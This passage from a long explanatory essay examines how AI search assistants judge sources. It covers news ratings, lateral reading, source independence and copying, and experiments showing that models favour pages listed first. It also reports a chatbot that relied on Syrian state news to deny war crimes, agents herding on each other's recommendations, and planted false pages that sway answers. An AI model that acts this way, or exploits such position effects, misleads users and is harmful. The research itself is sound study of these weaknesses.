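News-reliability ratings are meant to provide a documented assessment of a publisher to use instead of its fame. At NewsGuard, trained journalists and editors assess news websites on nine criteria for transparency and journalistic practice. Media Bias/Fact Check, a volunteer-run website, publishes reports on the history, funding and accuracy of almost 7,000 media organisations. An assistant could look up the rating of each page's publisher and give more weight to publishers with high scores.

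Many pages have no credibility score. *Query Smarter, Trust Better?* (Elsweiler, Donabauer and colleagues, 2025) analysed a set of searches about false news articles in which only about 30% of the results had a NewsGuard score. Media Bias/Fact Check had reports on 29 of the 40 sources that came up in a test by the computer scientist Michael Schlichtkrull, and nine of those reports were incomplete or lacked crucial information. Services that rate news outlets also have little reason to assess other kinds of sources, such as a town council.

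A single score per outlet is also coarse, because it averages over everything the outlet publishes. Imagine a newspaper that prints 1,000 stories a year and gets 95% of them right. It could be right about 891 of 900 routine stories (99%) but only 59 of the 100 that affect its owner's business. An assistant that applied the 95% figure to one of those 100 would trust it far too much. Sperber and colleagues raise this problem with their example of Joan and her prints. A better system would keep separate scores for different subjects, but raters would then have far fewer stories to base each score on.

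Some critics say ratings are politically slanted. Raters decide which practices count as good journalism and which disputed stories count as errors, and their politics could affect both decisions. Comparing or combining ratings from different groups reduces the influence of any one group. The website scores that Xu and colleagues used to assess AI Overviews, for example, drew on both expert and crowd ratings. Even close agreement would not rule out slant, though, because raters who rely on the same fact-checks or share an outlook can make the same mistakes.

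### Leaving the page to check it

Professional fact-checkers often investigate a publisher themselves. Sam Wineburg and Sarah McGrew compared how fact-checkers, historians and students judged unfamiliar websites. The historians and students tended to stay on a site and study it closely, so they relied on things its owner controlled, such as an official-looking logo. The fact-checkers soon opened new tabs to find out what others said about the organisation behind the site, which Wineburg and McGrew call lateral reading. They reached better conclusions, faster.

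Fact-checkers also practise click restraint, which means scanning the list of results before opening any. They can then choose a page by its publisher and description rather than its position. The students in the Cornell experiment often favoured the first result instead.

Nobody can investigate every publisher this thoroughly. Kubsch (2026) argues in *AI as a Partner in Learning about, Doing, and Engaging with Science* that vigilance needs calibration, because readers who check too little take on other people's errors, while those who check everything repeat work others have already done. Kubsch judges calibration by how readers use the evidence they have, not by whether they are right. Someone who believes an answer because it sounds confident is badly calibrated even if the answer is true. By that standard, an assistant that gives the right month only because the page ranked first has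 also judged poorly.

Leaving a page to check its claims helps only if the search finds better sources. In five large studies published in *Nature*, Aslett and colleagues asked people to judge news articles, with or without searching online first. Searching could make people more likely to believe false articles. Aslett and colleagues attribute this to the search terms people used, which were often distinctive words copied from the article. Reliable publishers tend not to use those words, so the searches led to data voids, where most available pages are of poor quality and repeat the claim.

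Elsweiler and colleagues examined the searches from one of these studies in more detail. People who ended up believing a misleading article made 354 (46%) of the 765 queries about such articles. People who correctly rejected an article made more queries on average (1.82 compared with 1.53) and saw results from better-rated publishers (an average NewsGuard score of 87.3 compared with 82.9). Their queries also shared fewer words with the headline. This doesn't prove that better queries caused better judgements, since people who already doubted an article may have searched differently. The publisher averages also exclude most results, which had no score.

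The same researchers then had a small language model, Llama 3, write search queries for 17 false articles. Poor first queries improved when the model revised them using information from the whole results page. In a study with people, search tips in the interface had little effect, but reading the full list of results seemed to help participants write better queries. This gives some support to click restraint. Besides helping searchers choose a link, reading the list may give them words that the false article did not use.

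Many participants in the *Nature* studies searched for the claim in the article's own words, so they were not necessarily reading laterally. Lateral readers search for the publisher, which avoids reusing the article's wording. But an assistant that checks sources this way still has to trust the search ranking, this time for information about the publisher. If hardly anyone has written about a website, the results may consist mostly of the site's description of itself.

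### Background checks for retrieved pages

*Generating Media Background Checks for Automated Source Critical Reasoning* (Schlichtkrull, 2024) is an attempt to give language models the information that a lateral reader looks for. In preliminary tests, one popular chatbot with web search relied on Syrian state news and denied war crimes by the Syrian government. Schlichtkrull argues that models should practise source criticism, as historians and journalists do. The International Fact-Checking Network, for example, requires its members to disclose any interests of a source that readers could reasonably think affect its accuracy.

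A media background check is a short text about a publisher, with details such as who owns and funds it, its known biases and which fact-checks it has failed. This is more flexible than a score because the reader can see whether a problem is relevant to the question. A state newspaper's ownership matters much more for a report on the state's wars than for a train timetable. Some background checks also warn about particular subjects, such as health or news about an advertiser.

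Schlichtkrull collected 6,709 reports from Media Bias/Fact Check, removed the ratings and tested whether models could write similar ones. In the simpler version, GPT-3.5 or a small Llama 3 model wrote a background check from memory. In the other, a program ran seven standard searches about each publisher, a second model extracted answers from the top results, and the first model added them to the background check one at a time.

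The results were poor. From memory, GPT-3.5 reproduced 22.7% of the facts in the original reports that the test covered, and searching raised this to 26.1%. Llama 3 improved only from 24.4% to 25.1%. The scoring method was imperfect, since the original reports scored only 84.1% when compared with themselves. When Schlichtkrull examined ten of GPT-3.5's search-based texts by hand, the most common omission was the name of a person or organisation, such as the editor. In three cases, the text left out a failed fact-check, which is a more serious gap for a reader deciding whether to trust the publisher. Both models are far behind current ones, so the scores are weak evidence of what is possible now.

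Natural News is a website known for conspiracy theories and false health claims. Media Bias/Fact Check lists online advertising as the site's source of income, while GPT-3.5 wrote that the site mainly sells health supplements and other products. A site that sells supplements has a more direct interest in what its readers believe about medicine than one that only sells advertising space.

Eleven researchers recruited by Schlichtkrull nevertheless found background checks helpful for assessing retrieved documents in tests with questions about controversial subjects and known misinformation. They worked on subjects such as automated fact-checking, so they may have been better than most people at using the checks. Models also gave better answers when they received the checks along with their search results.

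### The footbridge again

In the footbridge example, judging the source favours May, although the pages that support March rank higher. The council ordered the closure and the newspaper interviewed the engineer, whereas the content farm and the two sites that copied it have no obvious way of knowing when the bridge closed. Because the content farm earns money from visits whether or not the date is right, it is a poor source even if nobody there intends to deceive.

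The council does not deserve the same trust on every question about the bridge:

| Question | Council | Local newspaper | Content farm |
|---|---|---|---|
| When did the bridge close? | Strong, because it ordered the closure | Good, because it spoke to the engineer | Weak, because it has no known access to the facts |
| Did the council neglect repairs? | Weaker, because it may want to avoid blame | Often stronger, if it has seen inspection records | Weak, for the same reason as above |

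A general score for the council would hide this difference. An assistant has to judge the publisher on the particular claim, which takes more work than sorting websites into good and bad.

Even the best-placed source can be wrong. A closure notice usually announces a plan, so if the contractor arrived late and the bridge closed in June, the notice would give the wrong month even though its source was honest and competent. The newspaper's report that the bridge closed in May protects against this error only if the reporter asked the engineer when it had closed, rather than copying the date from the notice.

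## The case for judging the claim and its independent support

Judging the claim means asking what evidence supports it and whether anyone has confirmed it independently. A reader who judges only the publisher cannot tell whether the newspaper's reporter asked the engineer or copied the council's notice.

A publisher's reputation is only indirect evidence about any one sentence. Reliable newspapers print errors, and a content farm that copies a correct closure notice will give the right month. Reputations also depend on someone having checked earlier claims. In *Experts*, the philosopher Alvin Goldman (2001) gives the example of a predicted solar eclipse over Santa Fe in 2130. Most people today cannot tell whether the prediction is right, but anyone outside in Santa Fe that day will be able to. Astronomers who get many such predictions right earn trust on questions that outsiders cannot check.

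### Tracing a claim to its origin

Journalists who verify a claim try to find out who made it first and how that person knew. They then look for a second source that does not depend on the first. To confirm what happened at a meeting, for example, they would want accounts from two people who attended, because two people who have only read the same memo about it can confirm only what the memo says.

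Original documents and eyewitnesses are usually better than later accounts, because each retelling can introduce an error and adds no evidence unless the person retelling it checks something. A document may describe a plan that later changed, and a witness may misremember. It helps to have both, since they tend to go wrong for different reasons.

Schlichtkrull adds that good journalists and historians explain why their sources disagree, and mentions a worry about the "Google-ization" of journalism, in which reporters who rely too much on search get a distorted picture of events. This could happen if several reporters used the same top result as their source. Readers would then see several newspapers agree, without knowing that they all relied on a single page.

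A claim can change a lot between its origin and a later account. In *What to Believe Now* (2012), the philosopher David Coady wrote that Tom Ridge, a former US Secretary of Homeland Security, had admitted that the Bush administration manipulated terror alerts for political advantage. Coady cited a blog post about Ridge's memoir. A reviewer of Coady's book for Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews checked the memoir and found no such admission.

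Ridge describes a meeting shortly before the 2004 election at which cabinet members John Ashcroft and Donald Rumsfeld strongly urged a higher alert level. He wondered whether their motive was security or politics, but the level did not change. The blogger turned this episode into a political push that Ridge thought worth resigning over, and Coady turned the push into actual manipulation. Anyone who counted the book and the blog post as two sources would have become more confident of a claim that Ridge's account, the origin of both, does not support.

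### Counting origins instead of pages

Suppose a reader thinks a claim is as likely to be true as false, so the odds are 1 to 1. A source then asserts the claim, and such sources are three times as likely to assert it if it is true as if it is false. The odds become 3 to 1, a probability of 0.75. A second source of the same quality, working independently, multiplies the odds by 3 again, to 9 to 1, a probability of 0.90.

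If five pages make the claim but four copied the first, the odds are still 3 to 1. A reader who multiplies by 3 for each page gets 243 to 1 and expects to be wrong in about one of every 244 such cases, but the actual error rate is one in four.

Two sources are independent if, once the truth is known, the error of one doesn't help predict the error of the other. Independent sources can still agree often. Two good thermometers, for example, agree most of the time because both respond to the temperature.

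Many sources are partly dependent. Imagine a second author who sometimes copies the first page and otherwise investigates alone, with the same accuracy as the first author. The reader cannot tell which happened. If there are only two possible answers and each author's own work is right three times out of four, the second page has the following effect:

| How often the second author copies | Second page multiplies the odds by | Final odds | Probability that the claim is true |
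|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 3 | 9 to 1 | 0.90 |
| Half the time | 1.4 | 4.2 to 1 | 0.81 |
| Nine times in ten | 1.05 | 3.2 to 1 | 0.76 |
| Always | 1 | 3 to 1 | 0.75 |

In the second row, the author agrees with a correct first page 87.5% of the time (always when copying, which is half the time, and three-quarters of the time otherwise). The author agrees with a wrong first page 62.5% of the time, so the ratio of the two rates is 1.4. The second page now raises the probability by about six percentage points instead of fifteen, so copying half the time removes more than half of the benefit.

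Partial dependence usually falls between the two extremes like this, but the philosopher Zach Barnett describes an exception in *Belief Dependence*. Two students with complementary strengths may almost never make the same mistake. When they agree, their answer can be more reliable than one that two fully independent students agree on.

In the footbridge example, suppose that the bridge closed in either March or May and that each page, taken alone, multiplies the odds of the month it gives by 3. Counting every page separately gives March a factor of 27 and May a factor of 9, so March leads by 3 to 1. But the three pages for March have one origin, so together they give it a factor of only 3. If the reporter learned the month from the engineer, who knew it from being on site, the two pages for May are independent and together give it a factor of 9. The odds are then 3 to 1 for May.

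If the reporter took the month from the council's notice, each side has one original source, and the odds are even until the reader compares the quality of those sources. The content farm is a poor source, so it might deserve a factor close to 1, and May is still the better answer. New evidence independent of the notice, such as a dated photograph of the barriers or a bus company's record of its first diverted service, would be more useful than comparing the existing sources.

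### The guru and the followers

Goldman argues that when two experts disagree, a novice can't always decide between them by counting how many other experts support each one. He gives the example of a guru whose followers believe whatever the guru believes. Each follower is exactly as reliable as the guru, since they hold the same beliefs, but a thousand of them provide no more evidence than the guru alone. He makes the same point about a rumour that someone hears from four people who all accepted it uncritically.

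The proof uses likelihood ratios. Let X be the guru and Y a follower. The evidence from their agreement is:

(chance that X believes the claim if it is true ÷ chance if it is false) × (chance that Y agrees with X if the claim is true ÷ chance if it is false)

A blind follower is certain to agree in both cases, so the second ratio is 1 and has no effect. Someone who adopts only 40% of the guru's beliefs also adds no evidence if they are just as likely to adopt a false one as a true one. Goldman calls such a person a "non-discriminating reflector". A website that copies some articles and ignores others, without regard to whether they are true, fits this description.

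Y's agreement adds evidence if Y would sometimes have caught X's error. Y might have reached the belief without X, as a second eyewitness or through a separate experiment. Or Y might have checked X's reasons for mistakes and agreed only after finding none.

A small group can therefore outweigh a large one if its members are more reliable and less dependent on each other. Goldman would not advise a novice to believe creationists even if they outnumbered evolutionary scientists, because he assumes that creationists depend more on their leaders' opinions. He also rejects the philosopher John Pollock's suggestion that people should presume experts are independent until they learn otherwise. Two experts who have never influenced each other have often learned from the same third person. Pollock's presumption seems even less justified for web pages about a news event.

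### Can repetition count after all?

Coady (2007), in *When experts disagree*, argues that dependent opinions can add support, and gives a qualified defence of giving weight to how many people hold a view. Alves and Posselt, in *Desacordo e deferência a especialistas*, explain the argument with Coady's example of a weather forecaster. If other sensible people believe the forecaster because they know how accurate earlier forecasts were, their agreement is a reason to trust the forecast, since people who know little about the weather can still be good judges of forecasters.

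Alexandra (2014), reviewing *What to Believe Now*, finds this persuasive and discusses how Coady applies it to climate change. Even if most climate scientists relied on a few colleagues for their view of its cause, they would be well placed to recognise whose work was sound, so their acceptance of that work would give outsiders some reason to accept it too.

In 2013, the philosopher Jennifer Lackey argued that a person's agreement with an informant adds support for a claim if that person assesses the informant's reliability, watches for reasons to doubt the claim and compares it with what they already know. Lackey calls this autonomous dependence, and thinks the agreement adds support even when the person's belief rests entirely on the informant's word. She accepts that merely repeating what the informant said adds none.

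Barnett replies with an example in which Chad copies Beth's answer in a logic exam. By Barnett's test, Chad's answer adds nothing if an observer could have predicted with certainty, before seeing his paper, that he would agree with Beth. But suppose that Beth is right five times out of six, and that Chad double-checks her work, catches half of her mistakes and never changes a correct answer. The observer can no longer be certain that Chad will agree. Because he agrees with all of her correct answers and only half of her wrong ones, his agreement doubles the odds that Beth is right, from 5:1 to 10:1.

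Chad might instead check only whether Beth is generally good at logic. His copied answer then shows that he judged her good at logic, which is some evidence in her favour. But an observer who already knows about that judgment learns nothing from the copy. As Barnett points out, the judgment would count just as much if Chad fell ill and missed the exam.

Barnett's reply removes much of the disagreement. Goldman already gives credit to people who check a claim before repeating it, and Coady and Lackey are right that a careful choice of source can also be informative. But that choice is evidence about the source, so a reader who already knows the source's record should not count it again. People can also copy each other's choice of source, as they often do with reputations. On any of these accounts, the two sites that copied the content farm for its search traffic add nothing to the case for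 March.

Coady extends his argument to rumours. He argues that a widespread rumour has survived many people's judgement, because people usually pass on what they find plausible. Alexandra objects that people also find a claim plausible when it fits their prejudices, as the blood libel against Jews did in medieval Europe. Researchers have found that workplace rumours tend to be accurate and become more so as they spread. But colleagues have reason to care whether a rumour is true, several of them may know relevant facts, and they learn who is unreliable. These safeguards are mostly missing when a content farm spreads a claim.

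Sources that don't copy each other may still not provide independent support. Barnett imagines millions of people who tell the sex of a chicken by the same rule, which is right 90% of the time. If they always apply it correctly, their unanimous verdict deserves 90% confidence, the same as one person's, even if they have never met. Similarly, two websites that separately look up the footbridge in one faulty database will both publish its error.

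*The Value of Independence between Experts* (Wright, 2024) draws a similar conclusion about experts. Ten people with identical skills who each decide alone are, in effect, checking the same evidence ten times. Wright also finds a flaw in Finnur Dellsén's proof that agreement is more reliable when experts think for themselves. The proof assumes that independent and dependent groups are equally likely to agree on a true hypothesis. The result reverses if they are instead equally likely to agree on a false one. Wright still values independence because people with different knowledge can raise different objections, which gives the group a better chance of noticing an error. He thinks that discussing those objections can make the group more reliable.

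### When to fall back on the source

Judging a claim on its merits often takes expertise that the reader lacks. Goldman notes that a novice may be unable to tell whether an expert's evidence is correct or how strongly it supports the conclusion, especially when another expert disputes both. Kubsch argues that a reader needs related knowledge to compare the claim with, but does not need to know the answer. A reader with a misconception may reject true claims as well as accept false ones.

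When readers cannot assess a claim themselves, it is reasonable to rely on a source with a good record on the subject and no strong motive to mislead. For example, a reader who cannot assess a drug trial can still consider who paid for it. Goldman cites an analysis of published research on new cancer drugs, in which 38% of studies sponsored by nonprofit organisations reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with only 5% of those sponsored by drug companies.

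Some checks require little expertise, even on technical subjects. Anyone can look up whether a cited document exists and contains the claim. Kubsch cites a test in which a leading AI model drafted research proposals without access to the literature, and 44.5% of their references were invented. A novice can also notice when one expert answers every objection and another leaves several unanswered. Goldman treats the first expert's answers as a sign of greater expertise, but warns that quick and polished answers may only reflect debating skill.

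Copying can also be hard to detect, because websites can reword an article without linking to it. Shared mistakes and unusual phrases suggest a common origin, while a named witness or a new document suggests separate work. Without signs of separate work, a careful reader can count the matching pages as one and rely on whichever publisher is best placed to know. This will sometimes undervalue real confirmation, but it leaves the reader at odds of 3 to 1, with a reason to look further. A reader who counts every page separately and believes the odds are 243 to 1 has no such reason.

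Checking also takes time. Kubsch describes science as a network in which nobody has to catch every error, because others will examine the same work later. This division of labour justifies trusting a claim only if some of them do check it. A long chain of copied pages can make it seem that many people have checked a claim when nobody has.

A claim deserves more checking when an error would do more harm or when good sources disagree. Someone merely curious about the footbridge can rely on the month given in the council's notice. A shopkeeper claiming compensation for trade lost since the closure should ask for the contractor's site records.

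## Does being listed first change what models use?

A model can treat a page's rank as a sign of credibility only if rank affects what the model does. Selvam and Ghosh found that GPT-5.4's citation rate fell 42 points between first and fifth place, with nearly half of the drop between first and second. The drop could come from the order or from the quality of the pages. To separate the two causes, a researcher has to change a page's position while keeping its content the same.

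### Swapping pages in a frozen search

Moving a page in a live search can also change which pages the model receives, because a model that sees a different first result may search again with different words. Selvam and Ghosh avoided this by saving the full record of each conversation, including the question, the model's searches and every result, and switching live search off. They then swapped two results from the same search and had GPT-5.4 regenerate only the final answer. Because they were also studying formatting, they rewrote one page of each pair, once as plain paragraphs and once with headings and lists. A program compared every altered record with the original and stopped the run if anything else had changed.

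The two pages in each pair had to support the same fact, so that the model could reasonably cite either. Another model, Grok 4.3, read each page without its title, website or rank, and had to quote the words that supported the fact. The researchers chose 113 pairs, one per question, from at least 1,894 candidates, without knowing what the original answers had cited. A person later checked the 113 pairs and agreed that both pages supported the same fact in 103 of them.

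In one question, an infrequent traveller asked whether to use Mobile Passport Control or Global Entry when returning to the United States. Both pages in the pair came from the US customs agency's website, so neither had a better publisher. GPT-5.4 cited the Global Entry page when it was listed first and left it out when it was listed fifth. The model cited the other page in every version.

Few pairs were that sensitive. The higher place brought an average gain of 7.9 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.1 to 14.9). This was one of sixteen secondary comparisons, and it was no longer statistically significant after correcting for them. The researchers then swapped another 56 pairs without rewriting any text. The average effect was 0.0 points (interval −5.4 to 5.4), so a small effect in either direction remains possible.

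| Distance between the two pages | Pairs in the main set | Effect of the higher place (points) | Pairs in the second set | Effect of the higher place (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One place | 48 | −3.3 | 21 | 0.0 |
| Two places | 31 | +13.4 | 15 | −6.7 |
| Three places | 24 | +13.0 | 11 | +9.1 |
| Four places | 10 | +30.0 | 9 | 0.0 |

In the main set, the longest moves had the largest effect, as expected if position matters. The second set does not show this pattern, and both sets have only about ten pairs at the longest distance. Single examples such as the passport question are weak evidence because the model's choices also vary by chance. When GPT-5.4 answered again from identical input, 15% of its decisions about whether to cite a page changed.

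Order may affect how much credit a page gets more than whether it gets any. When the rewritten page had headings and lists, it received 48.4% of the pair's citations when listed higher and 37.9% when listed lower. This difference remained after the correction, but it covers only cases in which the model cited at least one of the two pages in both orders.

The method's limits matter more here than the exact size of the effect. Both pages stated the same fact, so the test doesn't show which one the model would accept if they disagreed. A citation also doesn't show that a page influenced the answer, since a model can attach a link to a sentence it would have written anyway. The input to GPT-5.4 included no rank numbers, scores, or other indication of what the order meant. Because the record was frozen, the test also couldn't measure any effect of order on later searches.

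### Larger effects in other experiments

Chen and Koudas (2026), in *What Drives AI Citations?*, found that list order had a clear effect in one model and none in another. They tested GPT-5.4 nano and Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, the small models behind the versions of ChatGPT and Gemini in their study, on 100 questions about home internet and business software. Each question came with eight real sources, each shown as a title and three paragraphs. They rotated the list so that every source appeared in every position.

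GPT-5.4 nano cited the same source in 60% of its answers when it was listed first and 43% when it was listed last. The difference was 17.6 points before rounding, with an interval from 15.1 to 20.3. Gemini's model cited a source in 57% to 59% of its answers wherever it was listed. GPT-5.4 nano may have shown a larger effect than GPT-5.4 because it is a smaller model, because the source moved all the way from first to last of eight, or because the eight sources did not have to support the same fact.

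The same work gives some support to the view that top pages are better. When Chen and Koudas sent questions to ChatGPT with live search, it cited 43.8% of the pages its search ranked first and 3.5% of those ranked eleventh to twentieth. In the experiment with rotated lists, the search's original ranking still predicted which sources the models cited. For ChatGPT's model, the advantage of top pages therefore comes partly from their position and partly from the pages themselves. The experiment detected no effect of position for Gemini's model.

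*What Gets Cited* (Vishwakarma, Kumar and Jamidar, 2026) reports a much larger figure. The researchers ran 252,000 trials on six models, including Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5.2. In each trial, they gave a model two product reviews with invented brand names, presented as web search results. Most trials tested features of the text, such as whether it mentioned a price, but 1,200 trials per model tested position. In those, the reviews were otherwise matched, and the researchers recorded which one the model cited first. The odds in favour of the first-listed review were at least 1,795 to 1 for every model.

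Expressing this result as odds exaggerates how much it differs from the others. A page chosen in 999 of 1,000 trials has odds of 999 to 1, but is only about 50 percentage points above chance. The task also encouraged an extreme result. Across the experiment, about 86% of answers cited a single page, so a model with two equally good reviews usually had to leave one out, and taking the first is an easy way to break the tie.

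When one review was plainly better, order did not decide which one the models chose. In trials that balanced the order, every model favored a review on the right topic over one on the wrong topic by odds of at least 221 to 1. Vishwakarma and colleagues call first place a "gatekeeper" that can decide whether a page gets cited at all, but their evidence for this comes from pages that gave models no other reason to prefer one over another. Choosing by position in such cases does the reader little harm, although it matters to the publisher who loses the link.

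### When the pages disagree

Position does more harm when two pages give different answers. Han, Lan and Kilicoglu (2026), in *When Evidence Conflicts*, tested this with 920 yes-or-no health questions. Each question came with one web page that supported the correct answer and one that contradicted it. Six open-weight models answered every question twice, once with each page listed first.

All six models were more accurate when the correct page came first. They averaged 82.5% in that order, 71.4% in the reverse order, and 82.4% without any pages. Reading both pages therefore made almost no difference to average accuracy in the better order and lowered it by 11 percentage points in the worse order.

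Reversing the pages changed between 11.4% and 25.2% of a model's answers, with an average of 18.6%. Because the only options were yes and no, every change turned a right answer into a wrong one or the reverse. It is therefore possible to work out which page the models followed:

- share of answers that followed the first page = (18.6 + 11.1) ÷ 2, or about 15%
- share of answers that followed the last page = (18.6 − 11.1) ÷ 2, or about 4%

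Average accuracy differed by 11.1 between the two orders. In the remaining 81% of cases, the model gave the same answer both times.

Qwen3.5-9B was the model least affected by order on average. Its accuracy differed by only 2.1 points between the two orders, which could be chance, but reversing the pages changed 11.4% of its answers. By the same calculation, it followed the first page on about 7% of questions and the last on about 5%, so the two effects nearly cancelled out. The zero in Selvam and Ghosh's second set and the flat result for Gemini's model are also averages, so order could still have affected many individual answers in those tests.

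Chance variation does not explain the changes in the health answers, because Han and colleagues compared the probabilities that each model assigned to "yes" and "no" instead of drawing an answer at random. Models affected by the order did not always become uncertain. Asked whether exercise can lower cholesterol, Qwen3-8B assigned almost all the probability to "yes" when the correct page came first and to "no" when the other page did. A user who saw only one of these answers could not tell that it depended on the order.

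The models had between 4 and 14 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training), which is small by current standards. The task also didn't let them say that the pages disagreed, which a good assistant could do. There were only two pages, so the first and last places were next to each other. The Synthetic Web benchmark plants a false page at the top of a longer list, which is closer to what an assistant might meet in a real search.

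### The top of a list or the edge of a text

Research on long inputs often finds a pattern that trust in the ranker doesn't explain. *Lost in the Middle* (Liu, Lin and colleagues, 2024) found that models did best when the relevant text was near the beginning or end of the input and worse when it was in between. If models favoured early pages because they trusted the ranker, the last page should have the least influence.

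Bernardelle, Civelli and colleagues found much the same when models checked factual claims (*Context Shapes LLMs Retrieval-Augmented Fact-Checking Effectiveness*, 2025). They gave five open models a claim and a block of evidence surrounded by text from Wikipedia's article about llamas. They placed the block at eleven positions, from the beginning to the end, in inputs of about 2,000 to 16,000 tokens (words or parts of words).

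Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy depended on where the evidence appeared. On one set of claims, it was right 62% of the time without evidence and 82% with the evidence alone. With the llama text added, its best result at any input length was 75% when the evidence came first, 76% when it came last, and 63% when it was in the middle, barely better than with no evidence. Qwen3-32B, a larger and newer model, was much steadier.

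An article about llamas has no search ranking to trust, so the effect must come from how these models process long inputs. The same processing could plausibly cause position effects in search too, though it is probably not the only cause. GPT-5.4 nano cited sources much less often when they were listed last than when they were listed first, and a simple preference for both ends of the input would not produce that difference.

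Shopping agents, which browse and choose products for a user, show a mixture of the two patterns. *Does Rank Still Matter?* (Wadi and Ma, 2026) compared 7,000 sessions by five models with data on human shoppers. The agents looked at more products than people did. Both were less likely to inspect products further down the list, but the drop was smaller for the agents. The agents were least likely to inspect products in the middle, a pattern not seen in people.

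Inspecting a product and choosing it are separate steps, and Wadi and Ma found that position affected the final choice mainly when the models were set to reason less. Some models were less likely to choose products in middle positions, and more reasoning reduced this disadvantage in all of them. So at least part of the effect depends on how an operator configures the agent. *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?* (2025), another experiment with shopping agents, also found large position effects that differed between models, and reports that changing the interface did not easily remove them.

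An agent cannot choose a listing it never opens, however good the product is. This is the same exposure problem, but here the agent itself limits what it reads. As with the students in the Cornell experiment, starting near the top does not show that the agent considers the top product better.

### What models do when they know the ranking

Rank inference requires a model to treat a page's position as a sign of how the ranker rated it. Most of the experiments above changed the order without telling the model what it meant. Han and colleagues described the two pages only as context. Selvam and Ghosh presented theirs as the output of a search tool, from which a model could infer that the best match came first. A changed answer in either experiment shows a position effect, but not whether the model drew an inference from rank or just made more use of the text it read first.

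In *Quantifying Retriever-Generator Alignment in RAG with Local Explanations*, Randl, Rocchietti and colleagues (2026) gave Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B and Gemma 3 12B ten short passages each, mostly of fewer than 100 words. The prompt told the models that the passages were "ranked from highest to lowest relevance". The researchers then removed passages in many combinations and calculated how the probability of each word in the original answer changed. A passage had a lot of influence if the answer became much less likely without it.

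Earlier passages had more influence when the passages were in ranked order, but when the researchers shuffled them, influence was almost even across the ten positions. The implications for rank inference depend on whether the prompt still described the shuffled passages as ranked.

If the shuffled version kept the statement that the first passage was the most relevant, the models read a false statement and mostly ignored it, which would be direct evidence against rank inference in these models. If the researchers removed the statement, the shuffled version shows only that position had little effect on the models in short inputs. The stated ranking could still have increased the influence of early passages in the ordered version.

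The paper does not say which of these happened. It prints only two prompts, one for Llama and Qwen and one for Gemma, and presents them as the formats for its experiments. Both contain the statement, so it probably stayed, but this is too uncertain to settle the question. Randl and colleagues write that they expected the statement to affect how much influence the models gave each passage.

Their other results mostly agree. In one condition, they put five randomly chosen passages first and the five best search results after them. The models relied more on the later passages, so content mattered more than position. If the prompt still described the list as ranked, content also mattered more than the stated ranking.

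The qualification comes from a score that compares each passage's influence with its position in the prompt. The score runs from −1 to 1 and is positive when the model relied more on early passages. For the shuffled lists, the average ranged from 0.00 to 0.27 across all 18 combinations of ranker, model and question set, which suggests a slight preference for early passages. The score cannot separate the effect of position from the effect of the statement.

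Hashemi, Ji and colleagues (2026) came closer to separating the effect of a stated signal from the effect of list position in *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades*, although they studied songs instead of search results. Agents based on 13 models took turns looking at 48 titles, choosing four, reading the lyrics and deciding which to recommend. In one condition, they knew nothing about earlier choices. In another, they saw how many recommendations each song already had, but the titles were in random order. In a third, they saw the songs sorted from most to least recommended and were told about the order in the prompt.

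Showing the counts changed what all 13 models recommended, even though the popular songs were not placed higher in the list, so models can respond to a stated sign of popularity alone. Sorting the list by popularity moved recommendations further from what the agents chose alone in every model except Claude Sonnet 4.6, with an average increase of 65%. Sorting changed both the order and the description of the order, so the result does not show how much each contributed.

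These numbers are a poor measure of the effect's size in a single answer, because each recommendation raised the count that the next agent saw, and a slight preference could grow over 720 agents. In all 13 models, the choices of the first 30 agents predicted a song's later popularity in the sorted lists better than its appeal to agents who chose alone did. The agents were also recommending songs, which, unlike claims, can't be true or false.

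Using the counts made some sense at first, since an agent that has seen only a title knows almost nothing else about the song. But the counts came from copies of the same model, most of which had seen earlier counts themselves, so the number of independent judgements was far smaller than the totals. Models designed to reason before answering were less affected. Other models' recommendations moved 2.4 times as far from their independent choices as the reasoning models' did when the lists were in random order, and 3.2 times as far when the lists were sorted.

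### Crossing place with stated rank

A better test would vary a page's place and its stated rank separately. Suppose two equally good pages disagree about when the footbridge closed, one saying May and the other March, and three other pages give no month. The researcher puts the May page first or last and labels it search result 1 or 5, in every combination. The March page gets the opposite place and label. The invented figures below show how often a model might answer "May".

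| Place of the May page | Labelled as search result 1 | Labelled as search result 5 |
|---|---|---|
| First in the input | 70% | 60% |
| Last in the input | 55% | 45% |

Moving the May page from last to first adds 15 percentage points with either label. Changing its label from 5 to 1 adds 10 points in either position. An ordinary search list contains only two of these four combinations, because the first page is also result 1 and the last is also result 5. Reversing such a list would show a difference of 25 points, from 45% to 70%, but not how much of it came from position and how much from the label.

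Even the 10 points might not come from inferences about rank. A model could favour a page labelled 1 for the same sort of reason that it favours early text. The researcher should therefore repeat the experiment and tell the model that the numbers are random. If the label still added 4 points, only the other 6 would come from the model treating it as a ranker's judgement.

This control matters because models can still be influenced by information they have been told is meaningless. In another experiment, Chen and Koudas told GPT-5.4 nano that the brand names on some product descriptions were random and carried no information. The same description still reached the model's top three in 80% of answers under one name and 39% under another.

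Assistants often receive search results without numbers, as GPT-5.4 did in the frozen searches. A second version of the experiment should therefore leave out the numbers and vary one sentence in the prompt, which would say either that the pages are in the search engine's order or that someone has shuffled them. If being listed first helped a page by 15 points in the first case and 9 in the second, the 6-point difference would be due to rank inference.

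Chen and Koudas have already run part of this design. They showed their eight sources without labels, with rank labels that matched the order, and with rank labels independent of it. They report a single position effect for all these answers together, with no separate result for the labels. Some of GPT-5.4 nano's 17.6 points could therefore be rank inference. They have released their data, so it may be possible to find out.

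That analysis would still be about citations, and the cited sources did not have to contradict each other. To find out which claims a model accepts, an experiment needs pages that conflict and should record the model's answer as well as the links it cites. It should also repeat every condition several times, since a single answer can change by chance.

Finally, the experiment could vary the ranker's accuracy, since a high rank can be real evidence. The prompt could state that the search engine's first result is correct 90% of the time on questions like this one, or only 50%. A model that reasons well about rank should rely on it more in the first case, while a simple preference for early text would be equally strong in both.

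## What happens when the top result is false

Most of the experiments on order used pages that nobody had tampered with, but on the open web some of the pages that reach an assistant are false or worthless. *SafeSearch* (Dong, Guo and colleagues, 2025) collected 8,933 top-ten Google results for 1,000 realistic queries. GPT-4.1 classed 380 of them (4.3%) as probable content farms, or almost four for every ten searches. The study also put 1,000 yes-or-no health questions to a small model, Qwen3-8B, with and without search. Search changed 46 of the answers, and most of the changed answers were more favorable to a risky treatment.

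Researchers measure how much harm one bad page does by adding it to a set of search results and comparing the model's answers with and without it.

### One planted article

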